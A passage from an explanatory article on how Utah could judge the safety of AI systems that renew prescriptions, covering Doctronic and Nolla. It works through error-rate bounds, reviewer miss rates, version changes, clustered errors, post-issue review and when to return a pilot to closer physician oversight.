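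The acceptable error rate must depend on the medicine. An unsuitable acne cream usually causes less harm than an unsuitable blood thinner, and Doctronic's list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. If ten of its first 250 patients took a blood thinner and the AI made no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1.2% for all patients together but 26% for those ten. Counting 250 renewals in each drug class, as Dinsmore describes, would therefore be a much stronger test of the riskier medicines.

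### Reviewers who miss errors

The error-free run limits the rate of noticed errors to 3.0%. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, the limit on all errors is that figure divided by 0.8, or about 3.7%. If they catch half, it is about 5.9%.

Nolla's use of two physicians should help. If each independently catches 80% of errors, together they catch 96%, and the limit falls to about 3.1%. But the second physician adds little if both miss the same errors, which may happen because they see the same questionnaire and photographs.

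The most worrying errors are those that no reviewer could detect from the file. Suppose a patient taking spironolactone tells the AI that a recent blood test was fine, but the test showed high potassium. A physician who reads only the conversation will approve the renewal too. Reviewers catch almost none of these errors, so even 1,000 cases in which they found no error would not usefully limit estimates of how common such errors are. The state could have physicians check a random sample of cases against the full medical record, including laboratory results.

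It could also measure how often reviewers catch errors by adding invented cases with deliberate mistakes to their queue and ensuring that none could reach a pharmacy. If reviewers caught 16 of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate would be 80%, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The test would have to continue throughout the pilot, because a physician who has approved 200 sound prescriptions in a row may read the next one less carefully.

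Independence from the company also matters. Doctronic's own physicians handle cases that pharmacists escalate, and the company's monthly reports include their observations. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, provides for state-vetted auditors to receive de-identified patient data for statistical validation.

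### Starting the count again after a revision

Suppose the company changes the prompt after case 60 and reaches case 100 without an error. Only 40 cases have tested the version that will go into the next stage, so the limit is about 7%, not 3%.

Restarting from zero after every change may be too strict, because some changes, such as a larger button, shouldn't affect which medicine the AI recommends. If a change does affect clinical decisions, the company can rerun the first 60 cases on the new version, as hospitals do with a reference set. This works fairly well for a questionnaire and photographs, but less well for an interview, because a new version may ask questions whose answers aren't in the stored record.

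In its agreement, Doctronic plans regular updates and "feedback loops" that use clinical outcomes in training the AI, but the review stages count patients "processed through the system" regardless of version. If the company revised the system every month and saw 50 patients a month, no version would handle more than 50 cases. Even if a version made no errors, those cases could only show that its error rate was probably below about 6%. The company could gather more cases per version by saving its changes for a few planned releases and correcting only dangerous faults in between.

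A company that may restart as often as it likes could also get a clean run by luck. Suppose the true error rate is 1%, and after each error the company makes a change that doesn't help and starts a new run of 100 cases. Each run has a 37% chance of being error-free, so the chance that at least one of five runs is error-free is 90%. The state would need to see the failed runs as well as the clean one.

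### Similar cases carry less information

The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but AI errors tend to repeat. If a model has the wrong maximum dose for a medicine, it may make the same mistake for every patient who takes that medicine, much as the model at Penda mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. So ten correct renewals of one medicine are weaker evidence than one correct renewal of each of ten medicines.

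Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. ρ is 0 if cases in the same cluster are no more alike than any other two cases, and 1 if they always have the same result. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would give about the same information.

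Suppose 100 renewals cover ten medicines, with ten patients each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 100 renewals provide as much information as about 53 independent ones, and the limit rises to 5.5%. If ρ were 0.5, they would provide as much information as about 18, and the limit would be 15%.

The team can't estimate ρ from error-free cases, because those cases can't show whether errors cluster. It has to use other data, such as the AI's errors in tests before the pilot, and should try several values of ρ.

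The problems can occur together:

| 100 cases with no error noticed | Equivalent independent cases | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewers, one version, independent cases | 100 | 3.0% |
| Reviewers catch 80% of errors | 100 | 3.7% |
| Ten cases for each of ten medicines, ρ = 0.1 | 53 | 5.5% |
| Revision after case 60 | 40 | 7.2% |
| All three, leaving four cases for each medicine | 31 | 11.6% |

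The last limit is almost four times the first, although both pilots had 100 patients and no errors. The figures for clustered cases are approximations, because the design effect was devised for averages, not for runs with no errors.

### What review after issue can prevent

In the second stage, a physician checks the prescription after the AI has issued it, which for Nolla could be up to a week later. The physician can still phone the patient, stop the treatment and have the company correct the fault before it affects others. Checking afterwards works best for harms that build up slowly. If a patient's potassium is rising on a 90-day supply of spironolactone, a physician who notices within a week may prevent most of the danger.

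Later review can't undo a harm that has already happened. Doctronic's list includes both apixaban and naproxen, a painkiller that increases the risk of bleeding when taken with apixaban. If the AI renewed naproxen for someone who had recently started apixaban, the patient could bleed before the review. The pharmacist might notice the combination first, but only if they knew about both medicines. The state could keep requiring physicians to approve renewals of medicines where an error can cause harm within days, and use later review for the rest.

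A monthly sample offers weaker protection. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, five of which are wrong, and physicians review 10%. The sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the sample, the chance that they notice one falls to 34%, so the fault could easily continue for several months. Nolla's physicians will also review every case with a side effect or an escalation, which should help catch errors that patients notice, but won't help with a treatment that has no effect or a serious condition that the AI mistook for acne.

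Utah may soon write this distinction into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language that the state's AI office posted in November. The draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of the particular output before it reaches the patient, so checking a sample or checking afterwards doesn't count. Systems without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's. A company therefore couldn't make the later stages permanent under this draft, even with an error-free record.

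### When to go back a stage

The state can modify or cancel the Doctronic pilot if the system misses its safety benchmarks. But the agreement's review plan sets no pass marks and no rule for returning to an earlier stage, so officials would have to decide what to do after something had gone wrong, while the company argued that it was an isolated case.

The company might be right, because one error in 500 cases raises the upper limit on the error rate only from 0.6% to about 0.9%, which is little reason to think that the system has become worse. After a serious error, prescriptions for at least the medicine concerned should still need approval again before they are issued, because until the team finds the cause, it can't tell whether the next patient will have the same problem. The same should apply after a near miss that a pharmacist caught.

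Minor disagreements need a more tolerant rule. Suppose physicians agree with the AI 97% of the time overall, and the state would send the pilot back a stage whenever agreement in a monthly sample of 100 cases fell below 95%. Chance alone would trigger this in about 8% of months, and there would be a 64% chance of it happening at least once in a year. The state could instead respond to a single low month by taking a larger sample the next month, and send the pilot back only if agreement was still low.

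Part of a pilot should return to closer physician review when the underlying model changes, because the earlier count of error-free cases covers only the old model. The same applies when the pilot adds a new group of patients or medicines, even if nobody has found an error. If Nolla added acne tablets to its creams, physicians should approve the first 100 tablet prescriptions, even after thousands of uneventful prescriptions for creams.
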